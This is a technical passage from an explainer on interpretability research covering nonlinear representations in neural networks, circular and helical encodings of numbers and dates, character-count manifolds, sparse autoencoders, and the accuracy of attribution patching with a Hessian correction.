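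A linear account can still be incomplete. Separate probes for the 64 squares treat "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" as unrelated, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that each direction combines a vector for the square and a vector for the disc's owner by multiplication. The board also doesn't explain all of the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often identifies the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable.

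For other networks, the choice of label may be less clear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

### A memory stored by magnitude

Some apparent nonlinearities remain even with a better label. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. A gate for each entry of the vector controls how much of the new input gets in. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. When the repeating starts, the state vector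 has to hold everything the network remembers. Networks with state vectors of 48 to 1,024 entries all learned the task, the smallest with 95% accuracy.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. They tested this with interchange interventions. They trained a rotation in which each dimension belonged to at most one position, copied the dimensions for some positions from another run, and checked whether the network then repeated exactly the mixed sequence. They next guessed that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the share of trials in which each intervention produced the right sequence.

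| Entries in the state | One subspace per token | One subspace per pair | Scaling by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Both linear accounts fail completely for the two smallest networks. The search method does not seem to be at fault, because it found linear subspaces in networks of the same size that did not receive their previous output as input.

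The behavior of the gates suggested the third account. In the largest network, individual gates shut sharply at different times, so the network stores different tokens in different entries. In the network with 64 entries, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and its magnitude indicates its position. The network outputs the token with the largest magnitude first, receives it back as input, and subtracts it from the state, so the next token becomes the largest.

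A small example shows why a linear probe can't read such a code. Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and three positions with scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the state is the sum of the scales at the positions holding B. The sequence BAB gives 1.01 and ABB gives 0.11. The second symbol is A when the state is 0 or 0.01, B at 0.1 or 0.11, A again at 1 or 1.01, and B again at 1.1 or 1.11, so no single threshold separates the As from the Bs. A decoder that works in steps can identify the second symbol by subtracting 1 if the state is at least 1, then checking whether the remainder is at least 0.1, which means the symbol is B.

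The state is still a sum of vectors, one for each token, but linear reading fails because "B in first place" and "B in second place" have parallel directions, as Garg and colleagues' distinction would suggest. Editing the state by addition works well. To replace one token with another, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between the two tokens' learned vectors, scaled according to position (the last column of the table). When they prevented the scaling from shrinking exponentially, accuracy fell to 21%. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the vector to add depends on the token being replaced.

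On the networks with 64 entries, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both failed to decode the sequence, but a probe designed to remove one token at a time was 98% accurate. The hidden-layer probe's failure would have wrongly suggested that the information was missing. In OthelloGPT, a probe with a hidden layer made a linear encoding look nonlinear. Comparing the two standard probes can therefore lead to either mistake.

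A better choice of concept, which rescued linearity for Othello, can only partly rescue it here. The next token to output is linearly readable at each step, since the network's output layer reads it that way. But the state also holds up to eight later tokens, and the interventions show that the network uses them.

In the table, scaling by position also works on the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each token. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates in these networks also close in order, so the scaling can approximate their effect. A successful edit therefore does not by itself identify the encoding, so the case for onions in the small networks depends on the failure of linear alternatives, of which Csordás and colleagues tested only two.

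### Separating straight parts from curved ones

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey and colleagues) proposes a geometric test that, unlike the previous ones, doesn't require a guess about what the network stores. It uses the tangent space, the set of directions in which natural activations can vary around a given point. A feature that the network represents linearly contributes $xW$ to the activation, where $x$ is its strength and $W$ its direction. Changing the strength moves the activation along $W$, so the tangent space contains $W$ and therefore $xW$. By contrast, when a feature lies on a circle around the origin, its contribution points outwards from the centre, at right angles to the circle's tangent.

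Suppose an activation combines a linear part and a circular part, as in $a = (x, \cos t, \sin t)$, where $x$ and $t$ vary independently. The tangent directions are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, -\sin t, \cos t)$. Projecting $a$ onto the space they span gives the linear part, $(x, 0, 0)$. The normal projection is what remains, the circular part $(0, \cos t, \sin t)$.

Mackey and colleagues tried this on a network with a 16-dimensional hidden state and two tasks to do at once. One was to add two numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours, where 50 + 5 = 2. Earlier research had found that networks solve such problems by representing numbers as points on circles. Each number $n$ gets an angle of $fn/53$ of a full turn, for some whole number $f$, so adding numbers becomes adding angles, and totals of 53 or more wrap round. The other task was to reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of them nonzero,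 which suits a linear code.

The network used two circles, with $f = 10$ and $f = 19$. Mackey and colleagues set one part of the input to zero and varied the other to find out where the network stored each kind of information. Four dimensions contained 99.5% of the variance from the addition task, and eight contained 99.7% of the variance from the list. They then replaced the hidden state with either its tangent or its normal projection and let the network finish. With the tangent projection, the network reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. It added as well as before with the normal projection but reproduced the list badly.

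A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden states had 28 features. Six related to the list, and the other 22 each covered a patch of the torus, the doughnut-shaped surface formed by all combinations of positions on the two circles. Counting each feature as a concept would therefore give 22 concepts where the network has two angles. The share of a feature lying outside the tangent space separated these 22 features from the other six almost perfectly.

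The network was an easy case because its circles were nearly perfect and its two tasks needed only 12 of the 16 dimensions, so the tasks could occupy perpendicular subspaces. On the helix $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$, where the same quantity drives the straight and the circular part, the tangent projection keeps only half of the first coordinate, and the rest of the projection lies in the plane of the circle. The size of this leak depends on the helix's shape, and Mackey and colleagues found it small in their own tests on helices. The choice of origin also matters, because even a straight line has a normal part if it misses the origin. Mackey and colleagues argue that zero is the natural origin in a transformer because the normalisation step rescales activations relative to zero.

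### The J-lens and the linear part of language models

No one has a list of everything a language model stores, so Mackey and colleagues needed another way to judge what each projection preserved. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed to turn a middle-layer activation into a list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix directly to a middle layer, as if all layers used the same coordinates. The J-lens first translates the activation with the matrix

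$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial a_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial a_{\ell,\,t}}$$

This is the derivative of the final-layer activation at position $t'$ with respect to the layer-$\ell$ activation at position $t$, averaged over positions $t$, all later positions $t'$ and a thousand prompts. The lens uses this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers. The matrix includes the off-manifold slopes, and Mackey and colleagues found that the readout partly depends on them. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts", which the model did not write.

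A function's average slope can differ from the slope of its best linear approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two are equal if activations follow a Gaussian distribution. For the function $x^3$ and a standard Gaussian $x$, both are 3. If $x$ is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.6. Even the best line leaves out the function's curvature. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error from using the average slope and the error from ignoring curvature both grow with distance from the final layer. This may explain why J-lens readouts are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the content emerges only later, but some of it could be present in the early layers and missed because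 a single matrix approximates the many layers that follow poorly.

Mackey and colleagues applied the J-lens to whole activations and their two projections in three models. The six sets of test items covered two-step factual questions, arithmetic, translation, rhyme, spelling errors and unstated associations. Each item had words that the model should represent when computing its answer, such as the intermediate result of a calculation. The table shows how often such a word appeared in the top ten.

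| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 41% | 55% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 51% | 42% | 35% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 60% | 57% | 21% |

Most of the readable content is in the linear part, and in Qwen, removing the rest made the readout clearer. Arithmetic was the main exception. In OLMo, the typical best rank of an intermediate result improved from 7 to 3 with the normal part alone and worsened to 26 with the tangent part alone. In LLaMA, each part alone did worse than the whole activation, which suggests that its arithmetic depends on both.

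These figures probably overstate how linear the models are, because the J-lens is itself a linear map. A low score for the normal part could mean that it contains little information or that a linear readout misses the information it contains. In the modular-addition network, after all, the normal part held the answer to the entire task.

The tangent spaces are also estimates. Mackey and colleagues took the 128 nearest neighbours of each input token's vector, found the main directions in which they vary, and used derivatives to carry those directions to the layer being studied. Estimates from neighbouring activations at that layer were noisier in the small network, and in OLMo the two kinds of estimate hardly overlapped. The split between the tangent and normal parts also depends on how one measures angles. In LLaMA, a measure that gives more weight to directions in which activations rarely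 vary raised the normal part's score from 21% to 45% and lowered the tangent part's from 57% to 52%.

### From small networks to large ones

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is a claim about all neural networks, so one small counterexample, the onion representation, is enough to refute it. This counterexample does not show how common such encodings are. A year after the GRU study, Geiger, who took part in it, still knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

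A network's size alone is a poor guide to which findings will carry over to language models. The GRUs used onion representations when they were short of room, since 30 symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions in a state with 64 entries. They used separate subspaces when they had plenty of room. OthelloGPT also had plenty, since two directions for each of 64 squares use only 128 of its 512 dimensions. Nanda notes that it is probably larger than its task requires, whereas language models are always too small for theirs. OthelloGPT's linear board representation is therefore weaker evidence about language models than the 99% probe accuracy suggests. Csordás and colleagues argue that the pressure to compress could produce something like onion representations in large models too.

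They did not test this in transformers, and there is a reason to doubt that transformers store sequences this way. A GRU has to store the whole sequence in one vector, and an onion representation can be read only in order, from the outermost layer inwards. A transformer keeps a separate activation for every earlier token, and its attention heads can read these in any order.

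## Curved representations found in language models

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists onion representations only under recurrent networks. Most of its counterexamples from language models are circles and spirals, on which neighbouring values of a quantity lie next to each other.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found their circles with an automatic search. They took SAEs trained on the activations of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, grouped learned directions that had high cosine similarity to one another, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They plotted the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. In layer 7 of GPT-2, one group's points formed a ring of weekdays in calendar order, and two other groups formed rings of months and of twentieth-century years. Mistral also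 had rings for days and months. The rings usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the rings. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, so a model can have the rings without being able to do the arithmetic.

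For the two larger models, the researchers reduced the activation on the day's token to its top five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to points on a circle. They then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried a grid of positions in Mistral, including points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

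### What a linear probe reads from a ring

If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), a probe for Monday with weights (1, 0) returns the cosine of each day's angle. The last column of the table shows the best linear estimate of the number of days since Monday.

| Day | Angle | Monday probe | Days since Monday | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
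| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | 6 | 4.0 |

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a ring and a linear probe returns 1 for Monday, any threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Monday perfectly, because a straight line can always separate one corner of a regular polygon from the rest. The same is true of every other day, so seven perfect probes are no evidence against a ring. The ring does leave a smaller margin, since the Monday probe returns 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, whereas it would return 0 for all the other days if each day had its own perpendicular direction. Noise will therefore make the probe confuse Tuesday and Sunday with Monday first.

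The probe for days since Monday does much worse. Although it explains 66% of the variance, it places Monday after both Tuesday and Wednesday. The representation still contains all the information needed, since two linear readings give the coordinates and the arctangent, a nonlinear function, converts them into an angle.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the activations after the first layer. The strongest fast patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose in a nearly straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number $n$ as a fitted matrix $C$ times nine simple functions:

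$$a(n) = C\,\Big[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]$$

A line combined with one circle is a helix, and this representation is a helix with four circles instead of one. The circle with period 10 works like a dial for the last digit. The number 37 sits at seven tenths of a turn, in the same place as 7 and 17. Adding 25 moves the dial another half turn, to twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths and matches the last digit of 62.

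To test whether the helix has a causal role, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation on the first number's token with the value the helix formula gives for another number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer in GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the activation's top nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit the numbers in any order. It is probably incomplete, though, because the principal components did better than the helix on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

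When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the numbers' helices to the last token. MLP layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the helices, but suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$.

The helix includes $n$ itself as a straight coordinate, alongside the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that this coordinate is too noisy for exact answers and that the circles supply the precision, much as the digits of a number do. Their preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would add considerably less accurately with the straight coordinate alone.

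Circles with the same periods also turned up in calendar problems. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August, it uses ordinary addition instead of going around its ring of months. It adds six and eight to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the patching results of Engels and colleagues, which show that the ring carries the month but not that the model does modular arithmetic on it. Overwriting the ring changes which month the model takes as its input, whatever method it then uses to add.

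### Counting characters in a line

The shape of the character-count curve, by contrast, contributes to the computation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. Suppose that lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word needs nine characters, so the model should predict a line break. The word "tin" would fit. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to compute the number of characters itself.

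Five attention heads in the first layer produce most of the initial estimate of how many characters the current line contains. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the preceding line break. As the line grows, the head spreads its attention over recent tokens. The balance of attention between the line break and these tokens gives a rough token count, which the head converts into characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but the heads shift their attention at different points in the line, so the sum of their outputs follows a curve. Heads in the second layer then refine the count.

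The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among these averages, which form a twisting curve within those dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so the probe alone would have suggested a straight line.

With a single straight direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart, or high counts would need enormous vectors, which the normalisation step would shrink again. With 150 perpendicular directions, every count would be distinct, but at a great cost in space. A rippled curve lies between these extremes. For a simple version, let the quantity be an angle $\theta$ and compare the plain circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with a curve in five dimensions:

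$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\,\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin 2\theta\big)$$

All the vectors on both curves have length 1, but close neighbours are 1.41 times as far apart on the second curve. The tradeoff is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. For two values separated by an angle $\Delta$, the cosine similarity is $(1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta)/5$. It drops from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 near 108 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Haiku's count vectors show the same kind of rebound, which the paper calls ringing. The paper proves that if each value should resemble only its neighbours, the best approximation in a few dimensions has this rippled form.

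**Comparing the count with the line width.** The tokens for line breaks hold the width of the previous line on a similar curve. An attention head can compare the two by multiplying one vector by the other, after transforming each with a matrix. If count $i$ and width $k$ were stored as lengths along a line, the result would be proportional to $i \cdot k$, which says nothing about whether the two are close. On a circle where each character takes up an angle $\omega$, the matrix can rotate the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, so that the product becomes

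$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. In Haiku, the cosine similarity between the vectors for counts and widths is at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After one of these boundary heads applies its matrices, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly above the count. One head is not enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Several heads therefore use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values.

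The model's final decision about whether to break a line is roughly linear, although the earlier steps are curved. Near the end of the model, the representations of the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions and curve only moderately. A flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

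The researchers tested this account with interventions. Deleting the six dimensions for the count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also inserted "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, into ordinary prose. The counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model became less likely to start a new line where it should.

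### A probe direction that rotates

The values in these examples can be read or counted from the text, but *The Shape of Beliefs* examines a quantity that the model has to estimate. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities it assigned to the next one closely matched the true distribution. The paper calls this internal estimate a belief. As the mean went from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, the activations followed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced a second curve. Adding the displacements along the two curves did not give the right activation for a new combination of mean and standard deviation. Addition, which Anthropic considers the more important half of linearity, therefore fails here.

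Nine probes, one for each mean, identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. The probes' weight vectors rotated steadily as the mean increased, so only neighbouring means had similar vectors. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but got worse further along the curve.

These probe results are weaker evidence of curvature than they look. Even if the means lay on a straight line, a probe with its threshold at 325 would fail to separate 400 from 450, because both are above the threshold. The probe weights would also rotate somewhat, because competing linear scores need a different constant for each value to pick out a middle one, and these probes had no constants, so their weights had to compensate. An intervention gives better evidence, because moving activations along a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average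 for 700 shifted the predicted mean as intended but made the predicted distribution much too wide.

### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

An SAE's sum can use directions only with positive strengths, and its training penalises either the total strength or the number of active directions. Four directions at right angles are enough to rebuild any point on a circle of radius 1, but the worst case, a point midway between two of them, needs a total strength of 1.41. Adding evenly spaced directions lowers the worst case by less and less, to 1.05 with ten directions and 1.01 with twenty. In a toy experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points from a circle could slightly lower their loss by covering it with more directions, each active on a shorter arc.

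The search by Engels and colleagues worked because directions that cover, or tile, the same curve are similar and so end up in the same group. In Haiku, ten learned features tile the character count. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Usually two features are active at once, and combining the active features closely reconstructs all 150 averages, with slight kinks at the feature directions.

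With tiling, a larger SAE might divide the same curve ever more finely instead of finding new concepts. In Haiku, dictionaries of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges, although some features split according to line width. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports less orderly tiling in another pretrained model, where SAEs divided some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and covered others with several redundant features.

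SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of every activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. As SAEs grew wider with the same number of active features, this linear part shrank, but the remaining, nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that the linear part contains ordinary features the SAE has yet to learn, and that the nonlinear part mostly does not. Searching for the best feature strengths for each activation, instead of using the SAE's encoder, cut the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

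This persistent remainder is nonlinear in how the SAE's error relates to the activation, which does not show that the model's concepts are nonlinear. An SAE applies a threshold to each feature, so its error can be nonlinear even if every concept in the model has its own direction. Coarse tiling of curves would also leave nonlinear error, but that error should shrink as the tiles get finer, unless wider SAEs use their extra features elsewhere. It is still unknown what the remainder consists of.

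### How a plot can produce a ring

A ring of weekdays proves little about a model if someone used the labels to choose the plane it appears in. Suppose a model gave each weekday its own perpendicular direction, so that every pair of days was equally similar. In seven dimensions, day $j$ would have a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Projecting these points onto two directions, one with entries $\cos(2\pi j/7)$ and the other with entries $\sin(2\pi j/7)$, would give a perfect ring in calendar order. Another pair of directions would give a perfect ring in alphabetical order. The circular map that Engels and colleagues fitted has this weakness. They limited it to five dimensions to prevent overfitting, but that limit constrains the fit much less for seven days than for twelve months.

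PCA doesn't use the labels, so its rings are better evidence than those found by methods that do. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, counting clockwise and anticlockwise as the same, and twelve months in about 20 million. Calendar order is therefore unlikely to appear by chance, even if researchers search several planes for it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) also computed the shortest round trip through the seven days' average activations in the full space, without any projection, and it followed the calendar.

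The order of the days shows that neighbouring days are more similar than distant ones. That pattern alone can make PCA produce a smooth curve. When values form a loop and their similarity depends only on the distance between them, the principal components are sine and cosine waves. When values $t$ run along a line from 0 to 1 and only neighbours are similar, the first two components are roughly $\cos(\pi t)$ and $\cos(2\pi t)$. Because $\cos(2\pi t) = 2\cos^2(\pi t) - 1$, plotting one component against the other gives an arch.

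Ripples can also arise without a language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest, settled into a similar rippled curve. The evidence that the curve matters in Haiku comes from the attention heads that rotate it and from the interventions.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

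A fitted curve also passes through points that the model may not use. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the weekday ring is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but found it tiny. Adding a clock time moved a day's position on the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Shifting the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size along a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model stores the time of day, but not along the ring.

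Uncertainty about the day also leaves the gaps between days on the ring empty. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved along one day's radius towards the centre of the ring, rather than around the ring towards the other day.

Activations from web text formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of context. They replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The original activations were scattered widely, including between the days, because each context moved all seven days together, and plotting many contexts at once made the gaps look occupied. Later layers were also least sensitive to small changes near the seven days, although Gupta and colleagues caution that low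 sensitivity may not mark the activations a model naturally produces.

Seven discrete features whose directions form a heptagon describe the weekday data at least as well as a continuous ring. The character count can also be described by ten overlapping discrete features, but the curve is a simpler description. With the curve, a boundary head performs a single rotation, whereas the discrete description needs a separate interaction for every pair of count and width features. The values between the features are also real counts, which the model distinguishes to within about five characters.

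### Why the clear cases are ordered quantities

In the survey by Lee and colleagues, all but one of the language-model counterexamples involve an ordered or cyclic quantity. The exception is a representation of the token "an" in GPT-2 Large. This pattern may partly reflect how models represent ordered values. Neighbouring values have similar representations, and this similarity produces a curve. Unrelated categories, such as dog breeds, have no order that would lead a model to arrange them along a curve.

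The methods also favour ordered quantities. To recognise a curve, a researcher needs to know which value each point represents and how the values are ordered. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups automatically, and the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers could not say whether other high-scoring groups were meaningless or whether they had failed to interpret them. Even for character counts, the team studying Haiku made little progress with probes until they used learned features to identify which quantities to look for. No one has a comparable numbered scale for deception, so a curved representation of it would be easy to miss.

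## How far attribution patching errs, and the Hessian correction

The accuracy of attribution patching depends on how the rest of the network responds to a change in an activation, whereas the rings and curves found in language models concern where activations lie. Researchers can measure attribution patching's errors directly by running activation patching on the same components.

### Finding candidates with gradients

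*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces the first-order estimate, $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, to work on pruning from 2016 and 2017, when researchers used it to guess which parts of a network they could delete. Patching every component of a large language model exactly would take an enormous number of runs. By the paper's count, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

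Nanda proposed attribution patching for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. A researcher ranks components by their estimated effects and then patches the top ones to measure their exact effects, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification. Overestimates do little harm because each wastes only one run. Underestimates are worse, since the researcher never checks a component whose estimate is near zero.

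Kramár and colleagues looked for such misses in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, including patching components in random order or in groups. But it missed some components because of saturation or cancellation.

Saturation affects attention. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. Where a weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if the patch would move the weight to the other extreme. The logistic patch from −4 to 0 in the first section had the same problem. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using gradients only for the rest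 of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

Cancellation can occur when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In this example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate from 0 to 1. In a test on Pythia-12B, this improved the estimates most for three neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, a sign of heavy cancellation, while the third had no direct effect.

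Kramár and colleagues call the method with both fixes AtP\* and recommend it for a single pair of prompts. When averaging over many prompts, they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. To bound what the ranking still misses, they patch random subsets of components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't.

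For patches to the whole residual stream, normalisation is often the main source of error. Nanda expected the approximation to be almost exact for patches near the last layer, because little more than normalisation and a matrix multiplication follows, but it was not. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, and a patch changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both have length 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. But the derivative is zero along the original vector, because changing a vector's length doesn't change its direction, so the first-order prediction is (1, 1). Treating the length as a constant gives the right answer here, and Nanda suggests doing so unless the model uses normalisation to compute something.

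Kramár and colleagues judged attribution patching by how well it ranked components, so their results don't show how close its estimates were to the true effects.

### Adding the Hessian term

Zhang and Wang measured that gap and tried to close it. Their correction adds the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$, to the estimate. This leaves only the remainder $\Phi(\delta)$, which satisfies

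$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3}{6}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3$$

where $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the patch.

Computing the quadratic term takes two backward passes. The first computes the gradient $\nabla M$, and the software records the steps that produced it. The second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ with respect to the activation. Because $\delta$ is fixed, the result is the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$. The correction is half the dot product of $H\delta$ and $\delta$. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

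If the score is $M(a) = a^3$, patching $a$ from 1 to 2 raises it from 1 to 8, a change of 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so attribution patching predicts a change of 3. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the Hessian correction adds $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 6 \cdot 1^2 = 3$ and raises the estimate to 6.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and the Hessian term at the start of each. With two steps, the estimate for the cubic function is

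$$\underbrace{3(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,6\,(0.5)^2}_{\text{from 1 to 1.5}} + \underbrace{6.75(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,9\,(0.5)^2}_{\text{from 1.5 to 2}} = 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75$$

Doubling the number of steps $K$ cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, which matches the $1/K^2$ scaling of the general bound, $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$.

The same quantities give a warning sign. The reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate:

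$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

In the cubic example, the score is 3/3 = 1, while the actual error is 4/3 of the estimate. A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the omitted curvature could be as large as the estimate. But the score can be low even when the error is large, because it uses only the Hessian at the starting point. For the logistic patch from 0 to 4, the score is zero even though the first-order estimate is twice the true effect.

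### Why a neuron's own curvature is a poor guide

Correcting with only the curvature of the patched neuron's activation function takes less compute, because that curvature is known in advance, but Zhang and Wang found that it gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Across three model families, the curvature of the output score was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was 0.04.

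The chain rule shows why. Let $z$ be the number that a neuron receives, $f$ its activation function, and $g$ the output score as a function of the neuron's output. Then

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\,g(f(z)) = g''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\,f''(z)$$

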